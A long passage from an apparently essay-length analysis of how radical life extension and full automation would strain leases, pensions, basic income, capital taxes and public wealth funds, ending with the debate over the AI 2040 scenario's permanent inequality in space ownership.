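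Singapore has eased the effects of leases running out. In some neighbourhoods with flats about 70 years old, owners will vote on whether the government should buy back all the flats early. Ministers were still working out the scheme's rules in September 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Learning points from private housing market to be taken into account*), and Stacked Homes expects the first votes around 2030 (*If you own an older HDB flat, how would you feel*). Older people can also sell the last part of their lease back to the HDB in return for an income of about 1,000 Singapore dollars a month for life. In the first half of 2025, 1,170 households did so (Ministry of National Development, 2025).

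This works because most people die before their lease runs out. The government advises buyers to choose a lease that will last until they and their spouse are at least 95, and it restricts loans and the use of compulsory savings for buyers whose lease will not last that long. It promises that the minority who outlive their lease will not be left without a home.

With 200-year lives, that minority would include almost everyone. A woman who bought a new flat at 30 would lose it at 129 and need a second lease to last until 200. She would need a 170-year lease to satisfy the government's rule, and none that long is sold. Selling the end of the lease for a pension would no longer make sense, because she would expect to be living in the flat then.

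She could save for the second flat. If it cost 400,000 Singapore dollars, its price never rose and her savings earned 3% a year, she would need to save about 680 dollars a year for 99 years. If scarce land pushed the price up by 3% a year, she would need to save about 12,700 dollars a year. Vera could afford either amount, but Joseph could not afford the larger one, and without an income he could not afford the smaller one either.

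Long-lived leaseholders would probably demand renewals instead. Stacked Homes reports that public pressure has led to renewals for a fee in China, Hong Kong and Malaysia. HKS Student Policy Review's *Rethinking HDB* warns that automatic extensions would make later flats more expensive, because the state would have to pay the market price for land it now gets back free. The young would pay for this, and they would have a smaller share of the votes. People under 30 make up 37% of a steady population if everyone lives to 80, and 15% if everyone lives to 200.

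Shorter leases would make land available more often. A 30-year lease would still raise about 59% of the full price, and someone with a 200-year life would expect from the start to move or pay again several times. A one-year lease that went to the highest bidder would be nearly the same as George's tax. A 20-year-old could then bid for Vera's riverside plot every year, but only if she had an income.

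## Hughes's basic income and other ways to share capital

The sociologist James Hughes (2014) addressed both halves of Joseph's problem together. He argued that automation takes away wages while medicine that slows ageing adds years that somebody must pay for. He concluded that the state would need to give every adult a basic income, and that the money would have to come from taxes and publicly owned wealth.

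### Pensions when people live to 150

Most state pensions depend on contributions from current workers. Hughes pointed out that in 1960 the United States had five workers for each person drawing Social Security, its state pension, and in 2012 it had three. He expected two by 2030. The ratio has fallen more slowly than he expected. The Social Security Administration counted about 2.7 in 2024 and expects a little under 2.5 in 2035.

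Radical life extension would change the ratio of workers to pensioners much faster. Suppose the population is steady, everyone works from 20 to 65, and the pension is half the average wage. If people die at 80, there are three workers for each pensioner, and each worker contributes about 17% of their wages. If people die at 150, there is about one worker for every two pensioners, and each worker contributes 94%. The government could restore the old ratio by raising the pension age to about 117.

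Hughes has some sympathy with raising the pension age. In an interview that Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024) published as *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, he agreed that 60 or 65 makes little sense if people live to 150. Healthy old people who kept working could more than cover the cost of their extra years. But they would need jobs, and Hughes expects machines to take those. He also doubts that governments can protect jobs for long. France cut its working week to 35 hours in 2000 to spread work among more people, and employment fell.

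Hughes may be wrong about when machines will replace workers. In 2014 he treated the falling share of Americans in work as one sign that machines were replacing people. Ten years later he said that most or all of the fall since 2000 came from baby boomers growing old. He still expects machines to replace workers but warns that such predictions have often been wrong.

Once machines produce everything, the number of workers per pensioner stops mattering, because retirement no longer reduces production. The amount Joseph can receive then depends on output per person and how much of it the state can collect from owners like Vera.

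Existing benefits would fund only a small basic income. Hughes calculated that if the United States merged Social Security, unemployment insurance, food stamps and its other cash benefits into one equal payment, each adult would get about $5,000 a year. That is a sixth of what Joseph spends, and it would be a large cut for retired American workers, who now draw about $2,000 a month from Social Security.

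Hughes still prefers a payment to everyone over a better pension for the old, for political reasons. He expects young people who don't want to pay taxes to fight with old people who depend on them, and he thinks a payment to both groups would give them a common interest. His evidence is that American politicians find it hard to cut Medicare, which covers nearly everyone over 65, and easy to cut Medicaid, which covers the poor. He would start with a payment as small as a dollar a month, so that the system would already exist when people needed it.

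Some conservatives like a basic income because it could replace the rest of the welfare state, but Hughes predicted that they would oppose the taxes that a liveable payment requires. In a poll from early 2014, 35% of Americans supported extending Social Security to people of every age, and 54% opposed it.

### A yearly payment and who sets it

No country has adopted a permanent basic income. The nearest example is Alaska, which has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion after earning 12.42% in its latest financial year. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), this year's payments began on 1 October.

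The fund is worth about $153,000 per dividend recipient, so a $1,000 dividend is less than 1% of each person's notional share. The state government took $3.8 billion from the fund, or about $6,300 per recipient. That money supplies about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend as they choose, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for funding.

Alaska once set its dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators must approve the dividend each year like other spending. They set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 in an ordinary bill. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, so after inflation the payment buys less than a third of what it did then, even though the fund has grown many times over.

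Over a life of 185 years, small differences in how fast a payment grows lead to very large differences in its value. Suppose the average income is $100,000 and the state pays everyone $30,000, or 30% of that. If incomes grow by 3% a year and the payment only keeps up with prices, the payment is worth less than 1% of the average income after 125 years. If the payment grows by 2% a year, it falls to 24% of the average after 25 years, when Joseph would have died without the treatment, and to 9% after 125 years.

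Joseph could still live comfortably on a payment that grew by 2% a year, unless the things he needed became more expensive as other people became richer. That could happen to land, and to the treatment if its owner raised the price along with average incomes. A law could protect him by tying the payment to income from capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends this, and adds that owners would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grew more slowly than their profits. They would have more than a century to persuade just one parliament.

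Elon Musk also favours a yearly payment. In April 2026 he called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheques, as Carl Rhodes recounts in a review for UTS, an Australian university. Musk expects machines to produce so much that the payments would not cause inflation. Even if he is right, someone would have to set the size of the cheques each year.

Income that people can save can be worth far more to them if they live longer. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, quotes a financial adviser who suggests saving a third of the check. At a return of 5% after inflation, an Alaskan who saved that $400 every year would have about $19,000 after 25 years and $3.6 million after 125. Joseph couldn't save any of his $1,200 because he would need it all for rent.

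### A stake that people can spend

A basic income depends on a fresh decision every year, or on a law that nobody repeals. Under basic capital, the state instead gives each person some productive capital to own. The simplest version is a single grant. At a return of 5%, $100,000 pays $5,000 a year for ever, but somebody who takes out a little more each year will eventually have nothing:

| Spent each year | Time until the $100,000 is gone |
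|---|---|
| $5,000 | Never |
| $5,100 | 81 years |
| $5,500 | 49 years |
| $6,000 | 37 years |
| $10,000 | 14 years |

Someone who received the grant at 60 and spent $6,000 a year would run out at about 97. Few people live that long now, so this plan would be sensible. With the treatment, the same person could then have 88 years left to live and no money. An unexpectedly low return could also use up the grant. At 4%, someone who spent $5,000 a year would run out after 41 years.

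Today, people who lose their savings can often rebuild them by working. Trammell and Patel say that without wages, neither a person who squanders a fortune nor their heirs could ever recover from the loss. They suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people spend their capital, much as it already stops people from drawing their state pension early.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly concludes that people must not be able to sell their stakes or collect other people's, because the stakes would otherwise end up with whoever could afford to buy them. Vera could offer Joseph $120,000 for a stake worth $100,000, and with only eight years of savings he might accept. If the law forbade the sale, he would keep the $5,000 a year, but he couldn't use the stake to pay for the treatment.

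A stake would have to be much larger than $100,000 to support Joseph. He spends $30,000 a year, which would take $600,000 of capital earning 5%. In the economy of 1,000 people who share $100 million a year, a 5% return implies that all the capital is worth $2 billion, or $2 million per person. Giving everyone $600,000 would take 30% of it.

A single grant to everyone now alive leaves out people born later. The state could instead give each newborn a stake, which would become cheaper as lives lengthened. In a steady population with an average lifespan of 80 years, annual births equal 1/80 of the population, so a $100,000 grant for each newborn costs $1,250 per person per year. With an average lifespan of 200 years, it costs $500.

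Another design gives everyone an equal share in a public fund that nobody can break up. *Redistributive Policies*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, describes a plan for large companies to give part of their stock to such a fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the public. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce what it owed. Payments would rise with profits without a vote to raise them. Each new person would still reduce everyone else's share. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would be about 3.5 times as large after 125 years, and the fund would have to grow at least as much to keep payments level.

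### Inheritance tax when owners rarely die

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, especially large inheritances. People generally care less about the money they leave than about the money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they had saved to spend in years they did not live to see. A tax on large estates should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. The state could use the revenue to add to small inheritances and give something to children who would inherit nothing.

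Longer lives would strengthen this argument, because most bequests would then be accidental. But few people would die in any year, so the tax would raise little. Suppose the 1,000 people own $2 billion between them, those who die are as rich as the average, and the state takes 40% of every estate with no exemptions:

| Average lifespan | Deaths a year | Revenue a year | Share for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
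| 80 years | 12.5 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 200 years | 5 | $4 million | $4,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 | $800,000 | $800 |

An estate tax like the American one would collect much less, because it exempts the first $15 million and misses most of the wealth in the largest fortunes. In this example, a yearly tax of 0.5% on capital would raise $10 million however long people lived.

Some governments already tax family trusts at regular intervals, because a trust can hold property for generations without an owner dying. Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value above a tax-free amount every ten years. Canada treats most trusts as if they had sold everything every 21 years, and taxes the gain. Parliaments could apply a similar rule to people and charge Vera at 85, 110 and 135 as if she had died. She would know the dates in advance, though, so the charge would discourage saving more than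 a tax on accidental deaths would. It would work much like a yearly tax on capital, except that the state would collect it every 25 years.

### Taxing capital every year

On average, governments now tax dividends and capital gains less heavily than wages. Gabriel Zucman, a French economist, finds that the very richest people in France pay 13% of their income in tax, while the middle classes pay about 50%. Much of the difference arises because the rich keep profits in holding companies and never take them as personal income. According to the UTS review of his book *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, Zucman proposes that anyone with more than $100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year.

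He points out that billionaires' wealth grows by about 6% a year, so they would still get richer after paying the tax. If average wealth grows by 3% a year, a fortune growing at 6% becomes 36 times larger relative to the average over 125 years. If the tax lowers its growth to 4%, it becomes about three times larger. The World Inequality Lab estimates that fortunes above $100 million have grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s. At that rate, they would become 36 times larger relative to the average even after paying the tax. A tax that works well over 25 years may therefore need a higher rate when owners live for centuries.

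A higher rate would reduce growth. Today growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology, and saving less leaves a country somewhat poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Trammell and Patel argue that this would change under full automation, because machines would build more machines and the economy would grow faster the more people reinvested.

The cost falls mainly on people in the distant future, who might include Joseph. Suppose the state can fund a basic income by taxing all income at either 10%, with the economy growing by 5% a year, or 20%, with the economy growing by 4%. The higher tax pays Joseph twice as much at first. After about 72 years the lower tax would pay him more, and after 125 years it would pay him 65% more. If he expected to die at 85, he should vote for the higher tax, but if he expected to die at 185, the choice would be harder. He could not wait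 72 years without an income, so a government might start with the higher rate and lower it later.

Capital can also leave the country. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. Factories can't move, but the investor can put all new money into the other country. At a return of 5%, the investor has twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax after about a decade, and at a return of 100%, within a year. Machines that lose their value quickly, as AI chips do, speed this up. Companies now have to locate where they can find skilled workers, but robots could run a factory in an empty desert, in international waters or in space.

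Countries could agree on a common tax and punish those that refused to join. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments from America to banks that did not cooperate. That worked because the American economy was far larger than the Swiss one. Trammell and Patel worry that, under full automation, a tax haven could attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it.

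Governments might avoid some of these costs by taxing capital only once. Owners cannot undo past saving, so a surprise tax would raise money without discouraging future saving, as long as nobody expected another. Japan taxed capital at rates of up to 90% in 1946 and 1947. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that few governments can do the same because savers know that a government that finds the tax useful once will be tempted to repeat it.

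Longer lives would make the promise harder to believe. Unlike an 85-year-old owner today, Vera would have good reason to fear a tax forty years from now. Hemel also argues that a government can frighten savers by taxing too little, because growing inequality makes a sudden seizure more likely. An owner who expected to live another century might therefore prefer a steady tax of 2% a year to no tax and a growing risk of losing half their capital.

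In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of every resident with more than $1 billion. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, and billionaires spent $378 million on the campaign against it, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

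The same voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) notes that legislators cannot overturn the ban but voters can, and the union has talked of trying again in 2028. Proposition 42 is a promise of the kind Hemel discusses, and voters could undo it as soon as the next ballot.

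Voters were more favorable to taxes on high incomes. Washington kept its 9.9% tax on household incomes above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for higher earners, and California extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000. These taxes would apply to the dividends Vera lives on, but would not reach most of the growth in a fortune whose owner never sold anything and kept the profits inside a company.

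### Making rich people spend

Trammell and Patel suggest that the state could also slow accumulation by making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth. American foundations already have to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The state would take any of the required amount that a person didn't spend, so the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Politicians might find it easier to pass because they wouldn't have to call it a tax.

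The minimum spending rate would need to rise with returns. If Vera earned 10% a year on $10 million and had to spend 5%, her wealth would grow by 5% a year to about $4.5 billion after 125 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, which would make today's minimum for foundations almost ineffective. They also mention a looser version that applies the minimum over a lifetime by capping what people can leave to their heirs, but this would not restrain an owner who expected to live indefinitely.

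The rule does little for Joseph. In an economy with jobs, Vera's spending becomes somebody's wages. If machines build her yacht and cook her dinner, the money goes to the machines' owners. Her fortune grows more slowly, but theirs grows faster, and they have to spend more in turn. Joseph gains only if she gives him some of the money or the state taxes her spending.

Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on all consumption, with the revenue shared out equally by the state, would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent the money. But an owner who reinvested everything for 200 years would pay almost nothing in the meantime. Adding a minimum spending rule would bring in revenue at once. If Vera had to spend $500,000 a year and a fifth of it went in tax, she would pay for more than three people like Joseph.

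### Which taxes keep working

Some economists have proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and sell their models' output. A tax lasts only as long as the thing it taxes keeps earning money, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect this one to fade. It still looks like a natural way to tax the companies that replace workers, and it is probably the easiest to explain to voters.

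In their framework, production needs both physical machines, including computers and robots, and instructions that tell the machines what to do. Neither can replace the other. People used to supply the instructions. Once AI can supply all of them, software can spread to every suitable machine almost immediately, so instructions become plentiful and machines become scarce. Because income goes to the scarce input, the machines' share rises towards 100%, and the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

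Suppose AI software earns 20% of all income when the tax begins, and the state takes 30% of that. The tax raises 6% of all income, which might pay for a useful basic income. If the software's share falls to 1%, the same tax raises 0.3%. AI companies could speed up this decline by charging less for tokens and more for something else.

Growiec and colleagues find that two policies keep reducing inequality after full automation: basic capital, and a tax on capital income that pays for a basic income tied to that income. Taxes on consumption, energy and land have weaker effects in their comparison.

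Basic capital and the capital tax can give people the same income but distribute ownership differently. If the state taxes half of Vera's profits and shares them out, she still owns the machines and can hide profits, move them abroad or campaign against the tax. She has less profit to hide and less money to campaign with if the state has already given half the machines to everyone else. Someone who needs the payments for another 125 years therefore has a strong reason to prefer basic capital.

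The comparison is limited because the framework includes no estimate of how high any tax should be and assumes that capital does not become more concentrated by itself. That assumption could fail if owners save for centuries, and a fixed tax on their income would then reduce inequality by less and less.

### Altman's plan and Sanders's fund

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combined several of these remedies in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed an "American Equity Fund" for the United States. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would pay every adult a yearly sum in cash and company shares. Altman estimated that this could reach about $13,500 each within ten years, and more if AI sped up economic growth.

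Altman anticipated some of the problems with stakes and promises. The government would not enforce deals in which people sold or borrowed against their future payments, and a constitutional amendment would limit the tax rate. But people could sell the shares they had already received, so Vera could buy them.

A yearly tax paid in shares would partly replace death as a way of breaking up large holdings. If Vera bought no more shares, her stake in each company would fall by almost half in 25 years and by more than 95% in 125 years. An owner who reinvested a large part of her dividends could maintain her stake. The plan also covers new companies once they are large enough, so it would include the firms that replace today's largest companies.

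US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take much more at once. The biggest AI companies would pay a single 50% tax on their stock, in shares, to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund at about $7 trillion and the first dividend at 5%, or about $1,000 per person. Some of the money would also go to housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

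That is about $20,000 of capital per person, which would pay for 12 days of Joseph's year. The payment could grow greatly if AI companies came to dominate the economy. But a one-time tax would not apply to companies that become large later. If newcomers repeatedly replaced the leading firms, as Millidge thinks happened in the Industrial Revolution, the fund would own half of a shrinking part of the economy unless it sold some shares and bought others.

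The bill would also give the public some control, which a dividend alone doesn't. An independent commission would manage the shares and could block company decisions it thought would hurt Americans. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would control companies it could not let fail. This worry is reasonable, and a larger dividend would make it more serious. If Joseph's rent came from AI profits for a century, he might vote against any safety rule that reduced them.

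Writers sympathetic to the idea point to funds like Alaska's. Cameron (2026) replies in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. One difference is that Alaska used oil money to buy a wide range of investments, so its dividend doesn't depend on a single industry, while the American fund would begin with only AI companies.

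### What each remedy leaves out

The remedies differ in how well they answer the questions of income, accumulation and newcomers when people live for a century or more longer:

| Remedy | Income for people like Joseph | Growth of the largest fortunes | People born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income that rises with capital income | Secure while the law lasts | Slower only if owners pay for it | Covered from birth |
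| Single grant to adults alive now | Runs out if they overspend | Slightly lower at the start | Left out |
| Equal shares in a public fund that nobody can sell | Rises with profits | Slower for the part the fund owns | Covered if the fund issues them shares |
| Inheritance tax | Little money, because few owners die | Hardly affected | Helped if the state gives them the revenue |
| Yearly tax on capital | Depends on how the state spends it | Slower if the rate is high enough | Depends on how the state spends it |
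| Minimum spending | None | Slower | Left out |
| Tax on AI tokens | Useful at first, then fades | Hardly affected in the long run | Useful at first, then fades |

None of these remedies guarantees access to the treatment. Giving people money helps them buy it, but the owner of the patent can also raise the price. Take again the company that sells the treatment to 1,000 people who will each spend up to half their income on it. Suppose the state now taxes all income at a flat rate and shares the revenue equally. The seller's best revenue from each group, in millions of dollars a year, is:

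| Price set for | No tax | 25% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest 10 people | 16.3 | 12.3 | 8.4 |
| The richest 100 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| The richest 500 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| Everyone | 2.3 | 14.2 | 26.2 |

With a 25% tax, everyone receives $25,000 a year, but the company earns the most by charging $39,500 a year for the treatment, and the poorer half still go without it. With a 50% tax, the company earns the most by charging about $26,000 a year, which everyone can afford. Joseph then gets the treatment because selling to him is profitable. It costs him half his income and leaves him about $26,000 a year, less than he spends now. The patent's owners, who may include Vera, get back more than half of the money the state shared out.

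Hughes insists that a basic income should supplement public services like hospitals, not replace them. Joseph's case shows why. If the treatment costs $1,000 a year to make, the state could license a manufacturer and supply all 1,000 people for $1 million a year, which is 1% of the economy's income. Joseph would then keep the other $25,000.

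## The AI 2040 dispute over permanent inequality in a rich world

Joseph's troubles so far have come from having too little. Suppose instead that machines have made everyone so rich that he can have the treatment, a good house and anything a factory can produce for as long as he lives. Vera still owns thousands of times as much, and neither he nor his children will ever catch up. A sufficientarian would not consider this unjust. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic defence of that view in 1987, arguing that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more.

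Writers on AI have argued about almost exactly this case since early 2025. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when a group of forecasters described such a world and recommended a way to reach it.

### The scenario and its epilogue

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the group's *AI 2040* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues describe what they would like to happen instead. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, companies publish their AI research, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The group does not expect governments to do this, but the later events in the scenario are its forecast of what would follow if they did.

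The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains its economics in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI takes over most office work in the early 2030s, and American voters respond with a "citizen's dividend" tied to the supply of computing power. It pays each person $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Two years of payments at the 2035 rate would cover Joseph's spending for more than a century. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project expects world output and the average person's wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. Alexander thinks people would probably have conquered ageing by about 2040.

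The dispute arose from AI 2040's epilogue about space, which has a supplement on how to govern it. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that officials in Washington would balk at auctions for galaxies. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim on resources beyond the solar system and may trade it for assets on Earth. People who were rich before advanced AI have the most assets to offer, so they permanently end up with far more of the universe than anyone else. The poorest are still rich by 2026 standards.

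The epilogue and supplement include some limits. Universal rights would include bans on slavery and torture. People might have to wait before selling a claim, and a tenth of all resources might go to those who had behaved altruistically. Another possibility is to release 10% of space now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

Everybody starts with an enormous amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, or half a galaxy for each person now alive. Our own galaxy has about 400 billion stars.

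### The case against letting people sell

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied within weeks, in *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*. The critic would be grateful for the future the epilogue describes and ranks it among the best 5% of likely outcomes, but does not consider its permanent underclass a tolerable tradeoff.

The critic's boldest argument is that unequal wealth would lead to unequal lifespans. Living and thinking use energy, and the universe contains a limited amount of usable energy, so a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. The critic objects that most people in the epilogue would die a thousand times sooner than the richest because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

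This matters much less for Joseph than it seems to. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so a person with a single star would never run short of energy while living anything like a human life. If the treatment stopped ageing and accidents limited people to 1,000 years on average, Vera and Joseph could expect to die at the same age, however many galaxies she had. The thousandfold gap would arise only between people who had also escaped accidents, perhaps by running their minds on computers with spare copies, and who wanted to live until the stars burned out. The critic is right about them, since a year of thought uses energy however rich everyone is.

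The critic's second argument is that the poor of a much richer world might still die of things that more money would have prevented. Poor people in rich countries no longer die of famine or plague, the critic says, but they still die because they ration their medicine, lose their homes or leave treatable illnesses untreated. The argument is plausible if somebody can raise the price of treatment along with incomes, but it is hard to believe that a person who receives $1.6 million a year and can buy treatment at cost would die this way.

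The critic mainly argues that the rich end up with most of space only because the rules let people trade their claims, and that those rules are a choice. Russia gave out shares in state companies under similar rules in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critic would ban selling claims, borrowing against them and leasing them for a thousand years. The law already stops people from selling their organs, their US Social Security benefits or their own freedom.

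Some readers doubted that many people would sell. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one pointed out that if everyone on Earth owned a slice of the universe, there might not be enough money to buy out more than a small minority. To illustrate roughly, the economy of 1,000 people has capital worth $2 billion, of which the richest ten own about $650 million. If they spent half of that on the claims of the other 990, they could offer each person about $328,000. Joseph would be tempted if he had eight years of savings and no income, but he could easily refuse if he had a dividend of $1.6 million a year.

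But people could sell their claim in any year and might never be able to buy it back. If 1% of the remaining owners sold each year, 22% would have sold after 25 years and 72% after 125. A waiting period would delay these sales but not prevent them. Long lives strengthen the critic's case, because each person has many more years in which to make one bad decision.

The critic underrates a drawback of the ban. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share, if only by mining it and sending the output home. But light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so Joseph would never receive anything mined there. Unless he moved or cared about what happened there after his death, he could benefit from such a claim only by selling it. The comparison with selling oneself into slavery fits a claim the owner needs to stay alive, but not one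 on a galaxy the owner will never visit.

The critic also proposes leaving most of space unowned for now. Governments would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years today, in line with existing wealth if politically necessary, and later generations would allocate each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a contest or a vote. The first sphere contains perhaps 17 million stars, fewer than one in 10,000 of those in our galaxy, so even if the rich owned all of it, nearly all of space would remain unowned.

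This would help the girl born sixty years later more than a ban on sales would, because most of space would still be unclaimed. But nobody could reach the second shell for at least 1,000 years, and the winners of the first round would have that time to change the rules. One reader of the reply similarly argued that people who own more use their wealth to take more, often through laws they have paid for. Another thought people might clone themselves to win extra shares. The critic answered that the rules could count a person and their clones as one.

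The critic also worries about the epilogue's effect today. People who expect their economic position to become fixed when AI arrives have a reason to take what they can first, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The AI Futures Project also warns that people who expect bargaining power to settle who gets what will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Politicians could also easily come to repeat the claim that a permanent underclass is acceptable while forgetting the condition that everyone in it is rich.

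### Alexander on voters and on moons

Alexander had written about such a world eighteen months earlier in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a response to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. That essay predicted that once AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice, every fortune would grow at the same rate and nobody's rank in wealth would ever change. Alexander gave eight reasons to doubt this, including that AI might kill everyone or change the world so much that property lost its meaning.

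The most relevant reason concerns voters, and Alexander finds it "pretty likely". People tolerate great wealth partly because the economy seems to need investors and founders. They might be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He says that if voters taxed capital until its return fell below the economy's growth rate, everyone would eventually be equal.

A simple case shows when this works. Suppose everyone earns the same return and reinvests everything, and the state takes a fixed percentage of all capital each year and divides it equally. If Vera has *x* times the average wealth and the tax rate is *τ*, her excess over the average, *x* − 1, shrinks at the rate *τ*. If she starts with 100 times the average, she later has:

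| Yearly tax on capital | After 25 years | After 125 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88 times | 54 times | 9 times |
| 2% | 61 times | 9 times | About the average |
| 5% | 29 times | 1.2 times | About the average |

Long lives help here, because a modest tax can apply to the same owner for centuries. But the result depends on whether people save their payments. If everyone except the rich spent theirs, total wealth would grow hardly any faster than Vera's, and her share would barely fall. Joseph would need a dividend large enough to save from, and the one in AI 2040 certainly is.

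It is harder to say whether voters would impose such a tax. A reader of the July 2026 reply argued that the usual defences of inequality, that it rewards hard work and keeps markets running, would fail once AI did everything. Poorer people would also no longer have the hope of becoming rich as a reason to oppose taxes. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should be easier then, as long as democracy lasts, since nobody would need a reward for working hard or starting a company. California's vote against a billionaire tax is only weak evidence against this, since the economy still seemed to need founders at the time.

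Alexander was more concerned that voters would have no government capable of taxing anyone. He suggested that the White House ask AI companies to instruct their models to obey the government over the company if the two conflict. He also regretted OpenAI's plan to drop its old structure, which limited fortunes without the need for a vote by capping investors' profits at 100 times their stake and leaving the rest to a non-profit.

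His second essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), makes a different case to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared they had only a few years to get rich before AI fixed everyone's place in society. He thought most futures end in either annihilation or plenty for all, and only a small share leave a few oligarchs in charge. Even in those futures, he wrote, his readers could expect at worst to own a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

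The arithmetic behind the joke about the moon is sound. If one donor owned 100 galaxies like ours and gave away ten, each of the eight billion people now alive could have 500 stars. In a world that rich, a little generosity or a small tax would give everyone far more than they need.

### Goods that stay scarce

The supply of some goods doesn't grow with incomes. Suppose a lake has room for 100 houses, each costing $2 million, and Vera has $10 million while Joseph has $100,000. If everyone's money grows 200-fold, Vera has $2 billion and Joseph has $20 million. The same buyers then bid the price of a house up to about $400 million, so Joseph still can't afford one even though he is far richer.

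Alexander accepts that old artefacts and land on Earth would stay scarce, but he doesn't think it a great evil if some people own more prestigious things than others. He adds that there would be far more places to live. He counts about 3,000 billionaires today, so even if each took a star, hundreds of billions of stars would be left. People could also move into virtual worlds and have any lake they liked. This would satisfy someone who wants a lake, but not someone who wants to live near their grandchildren or in the town where they grew up.

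Alexander also has a reply on status, though he did not offer it as one. According to legend, a woman called Veronica gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to his execution. Alexander says that one in every 2,500 American girls now has her name, while everybody has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. People win respect in many ways that don't depend on money, and a long-lived person has more time to find one.

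The No Set Gauge essay describes a bleaker possibility, in which AI is better than people at art and philosophy as well as work, and a person matters only because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Status would then be scarce and mostly inherited. But justice does not usually entitle people to admiration, so this is a weak reason to call Vera's wealth unjust.

Political influence is different, because people do have a claim to an equal say, and one person's influence comes at the expense of another's. If Vera and Joseph both become 200 times richer, she can still outspend him by the same ratio on campaigns, lawyers and persuasion. Owning a second planet would not give him more say on this one. Growth does not reduce this inequality, so a society would have to cap political spending or reduce the fortunes themselves.

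### Plenty that someone else can withdraw

Other people would still decide whether to pay Joseph his dividend of $1.6 million a year, and such payments can easily shrink, as Alaska's has.

AI 2040 includes some protection against worse outcomes. Around 2040, governments hand control of nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust, while people continue to run everyday policy. Alexander explains that the AI would refuse to help anyone attempting a coup. But it would not stop a parliament from lawfully cutting the dividend in half.

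Amodei's pledge might give Joseph the moon described in Alexander's second essay, but Joseph could not demand it, and no court would enforce the pledge if Amodei changed his mind. Once he owned the moon, Joseph would be more secure than a person living on a dividend, as long as someone protected his title to it.

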